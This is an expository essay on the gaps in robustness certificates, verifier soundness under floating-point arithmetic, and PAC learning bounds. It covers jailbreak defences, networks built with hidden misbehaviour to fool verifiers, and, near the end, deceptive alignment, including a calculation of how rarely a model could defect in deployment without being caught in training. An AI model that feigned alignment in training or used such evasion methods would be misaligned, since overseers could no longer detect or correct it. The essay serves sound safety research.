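Of all the classifiers that give the original answer with probability p, the proof uses the one that would do worst if an attacker shifted the input. That classifier divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If p = 0.99, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the input. A shorter shift leaves the centre of the noise on the original side, so more than half of the noisy copies still get the original answer. The real classifier does at least as well, so its majority answer also stays the same.

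Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. An unlucky sample can still make the bound too high, with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001, using 100,000 noisy copies per image. The guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 0.999 for each image separately, not for all the certificates at once. If 10,000 certificates each carried the full risk, we would expect ten to be false. An attacker who could submit the same image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, might have up to a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one false certificate. A smaller α reduces these risks, and Cohen and colleagues found that the choice of α makes little difference to how many images they can certify.

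### How many images get a certificate

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that receive both the right label and a certificate at a given radius. The table gives recent results on two standard tests. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The L2 results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion parameters. The L∞ results come from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

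| Test | Changes covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 up to 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 up to 108/255 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ up to 2/255 | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ up to 8/255 | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | L2 up to 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2 up to 1 | 22.4% |

The 35.3 per cent is not a record. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that Lipschitz-based methods lead at that radius.

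The last ImageNet network labelled 41.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 59 per cent wrongly. About 19 per cent of all the images got the right label but no certificate. In 2019, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of a sample of 500 images at the same radius, but its certificates carry the risk α, which those of Hu and colleagues avoid. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1 per cent risk unacceptable where security is critical. Whether avoiding that risk justifies certifying so many fewer images depends on the use.

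An uncertified image may be safe, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. Attackers can also exploit a classifier's abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified radius can make the smoothed classifier's vote nearly even, so it often abstains. This matters little if a person then reviews the image, but a content filter that let through every image the classifier abstained on would be easy to defeat.

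### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that are large in L2 or L∞ distance are hard for people to notice. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Brightening all of them by 1/255 moves the image an L2 distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.52. This puts it outside the largest L2 ball in the table, though hardly anyone could see the difference. Most networks would presumably still give the same answer, so the exclusion is probably harmless here, but the L2 certificate does not guarantee that the answer stays the same.

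Other exclusions do matter. Rotating an image slightly can change most of its pixel values, which can put it outside the distance ball that a certificate covers. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) shows an ordinary classifier mistaking a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test on German traffic signs in which baseline classifiers were right only about 50 per cent of the time when the lighting changed between night and day. These examples show that classifiers can fail under changes outside the distance ball, and that some of these failures need no attacker. They don't show certified networks failing, because the classifiers had no certificates.

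A certificate that covers small changes under one measure of distance can exclude small changes under another. BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network in the 2025 comparison, has a certified accuracy of 70.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes up to 36/255. Its accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent under an attack that could change every number in the image by up to 8/255. These results are compatible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing them all by 8/255 moves the image about 12 times the certified radius in L2 distance. As Cullen and colleagues explain, an attacker needs only one weakness and can choose whichever measure of distance the defender neglected.

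### Strong certificates for wrong labels

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Every prediction it made could be certified, but it would be useless. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, a metric researchers had widely used to measure progress. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct labels, but it can be measured only in tests where the correct labels are already known.

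*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can alter an image so that it still looks natural to people but receives both a wrong label and a strong certificate. The alterations were smooth changes, mostly to lightness, which people hardly notice even when the L2 distance from the original is large. One smoothed classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook.

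On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the altered images had the larger average radius at only one of three noise levels (0.31 against 0.30). At the highest noise level, they averaged 0.64, against 1.04 for natural images. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii.

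They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified by a method based on interval bounds, with an L∞ radius of 8/255. About 33 per cent of the altered images received a certificate for a wrong label, compared with about 28 per cent of natural images that received one for the right label. A user who took a certificate as a sign of a correct label would have been badly misled.

The theorems still hold. The ball around each altered image contained only images with the same label, but the attacker had moved the image out of the ball around the original. An attacker who stayed within the certified radius of the original could not have changed the label. But the system receives only the final image, so it cannot determine how far an attacker has moved it from the original.

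### Threat models

Every robustness certificate comes with a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do. A theorem about changes of at most ε does not cover larger ones, and this limit is stated openly. In Lakatos's terms this is exception-barring, and it is not dishonest. Sometimes the condition is also realistic. If a sensor's manufacturer can show that no reading is ever wrong by more than a known amount, an L∞ certificate for that amount covers exactly the errors that can occur.

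Attackers are not confined to the ball, and its shape has little to do with which changes people notice. Cohen and colleagues prove that if we know only the probabilities of the answers under Gaussian noise, the set of changes we can certify is exactly an L2 ball. By Lakatos's standard, a condition that comes from the proof is better than an arbitrary list of exceptions. But the ball results from the choice of noise, and the researchers chose a kind of noise that made the mathematics work.

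The reply fails when people forget the threat model. A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within a particular ball. It would prove that the network has no adversarial examples only if "adversarial example" were redefined to mean one inside the ball, which is monster-barring. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they still worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They support this prediction about users' behaviour mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees, which they think could turn into advertising if developers were not open about them.

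Researchers have also tried to widen the threat model. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier certificates for rotations and shifts in position, which work because simple formulas describe these changes. No such formulas exist for changes in weather or facial features. Some methods represent these changes with an image generator, but they need a lot of training data for each kind of change.

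Yang and colleagues avoid this by using a model that represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space. The model gives each image the label whose vector is closest. To certify a change of shape, they rotate the image's vector from the direction of "gyoza" (a dumpling) towards "triangular gyoza" and calculate exactly where the closest label changes. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77 per cent of the range and then becomes "samosa".

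This covers changes that no distance ball would describe well, but it needs new conditions. The rotation must correspond to what happens when a real dumpling becomes more triangular. This match between vectors and real objects is now the hardest condition to check, rather than the size of the change. Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch of up to δ, but the user has to choose δ because measuring it would need extra labelled data. A larger δ also leaves less of the range certified. When they compared their predictions with sequences of real photographs, the stable share of the range for aircraft seen from different viewpoints differed from the photographic reference by about 27 percentage points on average. Several other comparisons showed no difference, but this can happen simply because the label never changes along the reference sequence.

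### Certificates for language models

Language models are harder to certify than the image networks. Most are transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii. Text also needs its own measure of distance, such as the number of tokens (words or parts of words) inserted, deleted or replaced. One Lipschitz-based method they describe certifies language classifiers against a limited number of these edits.

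For chatbots, the usual concern is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the results. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a probability, not a distance. This resembles lemma-incorporation, because the new condition repairs the step that the evidence refuted. But the data for ε come from known attacks. An attacker could design a prompt that survives more character changes, and a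 jailbreak written in ordinary prose might do so without being designed to.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make their guarantee conditional on the prompt instead of the attack. They divide the prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker can change, randomly remove pieces of the changeable part, and combine the model's responses to many such copies. The certificate covers any alteration of up to a certain number of positions. On Llama-3, the defence reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. The lower rate was measured on those attacks and is not a certified rate for all attacks.

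The guarantee weakens as the attacker replaces more words. In a simplified version, suppose the changeable part has 100 words and each copy keeps ten at random. If the attacker replaces three words, about 73 per cent of the copies contain none of the replacements, so the attack can affect at most about 27 per cent of the votes. If the attacker replaces 30 words, only about 2 per cent of the copies contain none of the replacements. A paraphrase can replace almost every word and still make the same request.

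## Proofs about real numbers and networks that run on rounded ones

Most robustness certificates rely on an unstated assumption that the deployed network computes the same function the verifier analysed. The proof usually concerns a function on the real numbers, which can have endless decimal places, but the deployed network is a program, and computers round nearly every result. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the implementation gap.

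### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of binary digits. Double precision keeps 53 significant digits and single precision keeps 24. Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but not 2⁵³ + 1, and the next number it can represent is 2⁵³ + 2. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example in double precision, with rounding down and the steps taken from left to right:

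2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first sum, rounding removes the 1 when the computer adds it to 2⁵³. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. The result also depends on the number format, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

A single neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits that work among many parallel units. The order of the additions can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. *TAO* (2025) notes that scheduling can even make the same system give different results on different runs.

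Rounding can also break simple properties. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its single-precision version sometimes decreases.

### Attacks on exact verifiers

An exact verifier should answer every question about a network correctly. MIPVerify, a well-known exact verifier, turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver that computes in floating point.

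Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify on 32 images from CIFAR-10 and 32 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then searched the certified ball for an image that the running program labelled differently. They tried five standard implementations of each network and found such an image in 82 of 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate method of multiplication, accounted for 32 of the 82.

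CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding error. Jia and Rinard did get false certifications from CROWN when they also chose the network's weights.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues gave MIPVerify a network with deliberately hidden misbehaviour. Under small changes to the image, the altered network's error rate was 100 per cent, but MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the unaltered network.

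Zombori and colleagues ask what is being verified. Replying that the certificate was only ever about the function on real numbers would be monster-barring, because "the network" would no longer mean the program that people run. A useful repair needs a condition that real machines can meet. Making the hidden lemma of exact arithmetic an explicit condition would leave the theorem almost vacuous in practice, because hardly any deployed network computes that way.

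Two quick fixes fall short of this. The first is to verify a slightly larger ball than the one claimed, for example a radius of 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because the rounding error may exceed the difference, and a network can magnify its own errors. The second, from Zombori and colleagues, is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent, but the change disturbed the exact cancellation that had hidden the misbehaviour. In one test, MIPVerify then detected the problem for 98.3 per cent of the images. Zombori and colleagues offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that others are possible. Both fixes resemble exception-barring, since they avoid known trouble without repairing the step that failed.

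### Violations inside certified radii

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found the same weakness in the simplest classifiers of all. A linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its exact certified radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

which is the distance from x to the border between the labels. Rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. Jin and colleagues stepped from x towards the border and tried many neighbouring floating-point values, looking for a point inside the computed radius with the other label.

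Under the weaker threat model, an attack succeeded if the distance to the new point, as computed by ordinary software, was within the certified radius. Under the stronger one, a guaranteed upper limit on the true distance had to be within the radius. If the certificates were sound, every success rate in the table would be zero.

| Classifier | Highest success rate, weaker model | Highest success rate, stronger model |
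|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Over 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers on MNIST | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Ordinarily trained neural network on MNIST | 15.83% | Not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levelled off at around half, probably because rounding is about as likely to raise the radius as to lower it.

These rates exaggerate the practical danger. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attack moved the image by 333.6087764918924. An attacker gains almost nothing from this, because a linear classifier changes its label just beyond the true radius. Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21.11 per cent against randomised smoothing, but they did not separate rounding from sampling error. With 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100, the highest rate was 4.79 per cent, which suggests that sampling error caused much of the higher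 rate.

Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius would not guarantee soundness, because the error grows with the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a case with an error of about 1,000 in a radius above 10¹⁶. Their repair is rounded interval arithmetic, which uses ranges, as interval bound propagation does, but rounds each lower end down and each upper end up. For example, to three decimal places, ⅓ becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334. The certifier does the whole calculation on ranges and reports the lower end of the final one. Jin and colleagues proved that this radius is never too large, provided that the original formula is correct in exact arithmetic. With the repair, their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero.

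This fixes the faulty step in the certifier's own calculation, but rounding also occurs when the network runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats rounding in the certifier and rounding in the running network as separate problems.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues argue that a bound on a network's exact output need not cover the output it computes in use. Let f(x) be the chosen label's exact lead over its closest rival, so that the label is safe as long as f(x) ≥ 0. Let r(x; E) be the set of all values that the deployed network might compute for this lead in environment E. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the possible orders of operations. There are then two kinds of soundness:

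- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it certifies a ball, f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the ball.
- A verifier is practically sound if, whenever it certifies a ball, every value in r(x; E) is at least 0, for every x in the ball that the machine can represent.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic secures only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network runs in exact arithmetic too.

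Szász and colleagues prove their main results for a very simple task, adding up a list of fixed numbers with interval arithmetic:

1. The interval contains the exact sum. It also contains the rounded sum that a machine gets by adding in the same order as the verifier.
2. If the environment allows every order, there are lists for which the verifier's interval misses a sum that the machine can produce.
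3. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible rounded sum.

For the second result, take the numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³. If the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, every step is exact, so its interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 with the usual rounding to the nearest value loses both 1s and gets 2⁵³.

The third result blocks an obvious remedy, having the verifier always use the worst order. Adding 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25 gives 2⁵³ + 6 when starting with the largest number, but 2⁵³ + 4 when starting with the smallest. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

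Each order of operations has an interval that covers its result, but practical soundness requires a single interval that covers the results of every order. The gap comes from where "for every" appears in the statement, as it did with uniform convergence.

Neural networks are built from sums, so they have the same problem. The proofs also apply to methods that track formulas instead of ranges, and to one that widens its intervals to allow for rounding. In experiments, Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested, using networks designed for that purpose.

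The second result proves that a guarantee is missing, but not that any particular deployment will fail. It assumes that the environment allows every order of operations, while a real software library may use only a few. This difference may be why researchers disagree about ERAN, an older set of verification tools. Murray describes it as sound for floating-point execution, whereas Szász and colleagues say it is not sound when the order can vary, despite the claim in its manual.

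### Fixing the order or changing the numbers

One repair is to require a fixed order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision and allows for the same rounding. This is lemma-incorporation, since it turns an unstated premise of the proof into a condition of the theorem. Jia and Rinard had already recommended stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. But the condition is easy to break, because a new graphics processor or a library update could change the order and invalidate the certificate.

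Another repair is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a whole multiple of some small step. Computers add such numbers as integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a total is too large to store. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the error is limited. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification. Converting the network makes the hidden lemma much easier to satisfy, but engineers must then verify the converted network, because it computes a slightly different function from the original.

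A third option is to verify the program's code directly, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues studied general software verifiers advertised as supporting this. According to Murray, the largest network in their benchmark has only 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

### A certifier that allows for rounding

Murray's certifier accounts for rounding error without assuming a fixed order of operations. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which the rounded network lacks because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding error.

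In single precision, each basic operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, apart from a tiny extra error near zero. When a neuron adds n products, the total error is at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' sizes, whatever the order. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, γₙ is about 0.005 per cent. The same bound deals with the example of 1, 1 and 2⁵³. In double precision, u is 2⁻⁵³, so the bound allows an error of about 3, and the rounded sum is only 2 below the exact one.

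The certifier carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. It certifies an image for radius ε if, for every rival label,

(computed lead) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead, E₁ limits the rounding error for the original image, and E₂ limits it for every other input in the ball. Without E₁ and E₂, this is the usual test.

The table gives Murray's results for certified accuracy. In the last column, measurements from a double-precision run of the same network replace some of the worst-case estimates. All the networks run in single precision, and the radii are L2 distances.

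| Test | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

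Allowing for rounding more than halves the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but has little effect on the other datasets. CIFAR-10 is affected more because the rounding bound grows with the size of the input, and its inputs are about 207 times as large as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same design.

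Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. Several conditions remain:

- The machine must round to the nearest value and keep very small numbers. TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, replaces very small single-precision numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case on paper but not in Rocq.
- The activation functions, which neurons apply to their sums, must involve no rounding. This admits ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid.
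- No number may become too large to store. The certifier checks this itself.
- The Rocq proof takes some standard facts about matrices as axioms.
- The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

The Rocq proof also covers only one order of addition. The bound holds for every order, but Murray relies on a standard textbook result to show this, so the part that answers Szász and colleagues is proved, but not in Rocq. The theory does not cover special hardware routines that merge or rearrange operations.

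Even so, this is the most complete lemma-incorporation among the repairs. The false assumption was that the deployed network matches the exact one. Murray replaces it with a limit on how far the two can differ, calculates that limit for each input, and includes it in the certification test. The remaining conditions are narrower than "the network computes in exact arithmetic", and many real programs can meet them.

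### How often rounding matters without an attacker

Rounding seems to matter very little for an ordinary network in single precision. Murray applied a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic to three normally trained networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. A search around each certified test image found no other image within the standard radius that the running program labelled differently. The search could have missed some, but the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the certifier's test by a wide margin.

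False certificates did exist for the same networks, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. These radii are tens of thousands of times smaller than those in the table, so nobody would rely on certificates at that scale. But the evidence comes from three small networks, and there is little experience with real use. In 2022 Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed certified system.

Lower precision increases the risk. In a 16-bit format, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009. In that format, γₙ for an MNIST image also rises from 0.005 per cent to about 47 per cent, which makes the bound useless, and the new certifier certifies nothing.

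The exclusion matters most when someone else supplies the network. Zombori and colleagues point out that if a regulator used a verifier to approve AI systems, the developer submitting a network would have chosen its weights. Murray tested this situation by altering the weights of the three networks, which lowered each one's accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the standard radii, the search now refuted at least 24 certificates for MNIST (0.25 per cent of those issued), 204 for Fashion MNIST (2.5 per cent) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent). The certifier that assumes exact arithmetic could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals, while the new certifier certified no images for any of the altered networks.

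## Learning bounds and what an average error leaves open

Unlike a robustness certificate, which covers one input at a time, a learning bound covers a whole distribution of inputs, but only on average. Most learning bounds belong to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An algorithm receives n labelled examples and picks a hypothesis, which is a function from inputs to labels, from a set H. "Approximately correct" means that the hypothesis mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs, and "probably" means that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples.

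### The basic bound

In the simplest case, H is finite and contains a hypothesis that is never wrong. The algorithm picks any hypothesis that labels all n training examples correctly. The proof has four steps:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error is above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. Because the examples are i.i.d., it labels all n correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
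3. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them labels all n correctly is at most |H|e^(−εn).
4. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

Suppose 100 bits are enough to specify any hypothesis, so |H| = 2¹⁰⁰. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is (69.3 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 0.74 per cent.

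If H contains no perfect hypothesis, a similar argument limits how far the true error can exceed the training error to √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/2n), or about 6.1 percentage points here. For infinite sets, a measure of complexity called the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, and the proof needs a technical condition called measurability. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, points out that such bounds don't depend on the distribution. They hold equally for photographs and medical records, as long as the examples are i.i.d.

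### Rare disasters

In ten million uses, an error rate of 0.74 per cent allows about 74,000 errors. All of them could be trivial, or some could be fatal, because correctable and irreversible errors count equally in the average. Weighting each error by the harm it does doesn't help much, since the bound then grows in proportion to the greatest possible harm.

Suppose a system causes a disaster on one input in a million. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 99 per cent chance of containing no such input, but we would expect ten disasters in ten million uses. The algorithm would need about 740 million examples to lower the bound to one error in ten million. Testing a single finished system requires fewer examples, because H then has only one member, but it would still take about 46 million tests without a failure.

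Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event we would not accept even once, and notes that machine learning typically can't reliably avoid one without strong statistical assumptions. Christiano's alternative replaces those assumptions with an oracle, a judge that can recognise a catastrophe in any record of observations and actions, including an invented one. Before each real episode, the developers would:

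1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe in any of the records, add that record to the training data with a penalty and start again.

A competent learner eventually stops causing catastrophes. This result holds for every environment, not just the average one, but it requires that some policy avoid catastrophe in all of them. Some environments end badly whatever the agent does, so to meet this requirement the oracle has to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes. The bigger obstacle is that the first step takes an exponentially long search.

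Adversarial training replaces that search with one by people or AI systems, then trains the model on the failures they find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a language task in which the text had to avoid describing injuries. But a search that finds no failures proves little about very rare catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that users might later search harder than the testers did.

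The Center instead hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a network to be active together, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure with any feasible number of tests. But independence is a strong assumption, and a system that deliberately sought a catastrophe would activate the features together. When the Center described these methods, they had not yet outperformed importance sampling, a standard technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

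### When the inputs change

The basic bound also assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution. Let P be that distribution and Q the distribution in use. Suppose the correct label for each input stays the same, and no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Then

error under Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M·P(x) = M × (error under P)

where the sums run over the inputs that the system gets wrong.

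The error can grow this much. Suppose a self-driving car fails on every trip in snow and on no others, and 0.74 per cent of its training trips were in snow. If 74 per cent of its trips after deployment are in snow, M is 100 and the error rate is 74 per cent. Once M passes about 135, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and no longer rules out any error rate.

M has no upper limit when someone chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds one failing input x can submit it every time, which makes M equal to 1/P(x). If the training distribution never produces x, M is infinite.

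The i.i.d. condition is good by Lakatos's standard because it comes from the proof, whose second step fails without it. Monster-barring happens afterwards, when people claim that a model "generalises to new cases" and use "new cases" to mean only new draws from the training distribution.

Even without an attacker, a change in the inputs can reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The training process rewards an agent when the lamp is on. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing buttons behave identically, so no amount of this training data can distinguish them. If the wire to the lamp later breaks, the second agent will keep pressing the button. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022)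 call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal even though its designers specified the right one.

### Models that can tell they are deployed

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. They call this deceptive alignment. It needs a model that plans towards an objective of its own, and three further conditions:

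- The objective extends beyond the next change to the model's parameters.
- The model understands that training selects it for some other objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

In one example, an agent moves around a small grid five times, twice in training and three times in deployment. The designers want it to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. If it goes to B in training, the designers change its goal, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A both times in training, it keeps its goal and reaches B all three times in deployment.

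Such a model satisfies every bound of the kind described above, with zero training error and zero true error on the training distribution. Adding examples makes the bound smaller without making the model safer. The model is a pathological case for the claim that a well-trained system behaves well, and the theorem excludes it by assuming that P and Q are the same.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can remove every difference between training and deployment, partly because a system that never encounters anything new isn't very useful. A model might also detect that its parameters have stopped changing, or that its input contains the factors of a number that nobody could factorise during training. Most such differences are harmless for an ordinary model. For example, a new date in every prompt makes M infinite, but this matters only if the model's behaviour depends on the date.

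Even a model that can't tell training from deployment might gamble. If the agent on the grid doesn't know which episode it is in and goes to B with probability p, the expected number of visits to B is

p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)²

This is largest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56 (the paper gives 0.61), where it is about 1.13, compared with 1 for always going to B. Such a high rate would be obvious in a longer training run, but a lower one might not be. The Alignment Research Center points out that models usually spend more time in deployment than in training. A model that defected at random once in a million uses would probably get through 10,000 training examples unnoticed, but would almost certainly defect within ten million uses. This can happen even when the i.i.d. condition holds, because a low average error still allows rare disasters.

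Researchers still disagree about how likely any of this is. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that blackmail and sabotage by models may already be malign, but that no one has proven models can develop a stable goal of undermining human control. A learning bound can't help settle the question, because it would be the same for an honest model and a deceptive one. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal workings.

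### PAC-Bayes bounds

The basic bound is also useless for large networks if every possible parameter setting counts as a hypothesis. With a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|H| ≈ 11 billion, so the bound stays above 100 per cent until the training set has more than 11 billion examples.

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by treating hypotheses unequally. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The proof then allows h a failure probability of δP(h) instead of δ/|H|, which replaces ln|H| in the bound with ln(1/P(h)). If the weights favour hypotheses with short descriptions, this term is about C ln 2 for a hypothesis that takes C bits to describe, however large H is. More general versions cover hypotheses drawn at random from a distribution, and replace this term with the KL divergence between that distribution and the original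 weights.

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to get a non-vacuous bound for a small network on handwritten digits. By 2024 Lotfi and colleagues had one for LLaMA2, a large language model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the LLaMA2 bound applies to a version compressed to two bits per parameter and might not hold for the original.

"Non-vacuous" can also be a low standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds two models' next-token prediction error, in bits. It counts a bound as non-vacuous if the bound is lower than the error from guessing uniformly among all the tokens.

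| Model | Calibration examples | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The best bound for GPT-2 Small is less than one bit better than guessing, although the model itself is more than eight bits better.

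Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtain bounds much closer to measured performance in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They study models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Training starts from a fixed base model, so they only need to describe the change to its parameters. They train a large "teacher" in the usual way, train a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and then round those numbers. The student keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and its update is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's.

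With n prompts and k sampled answers to each, true accuracy falls below measured accuracy by at most

(1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

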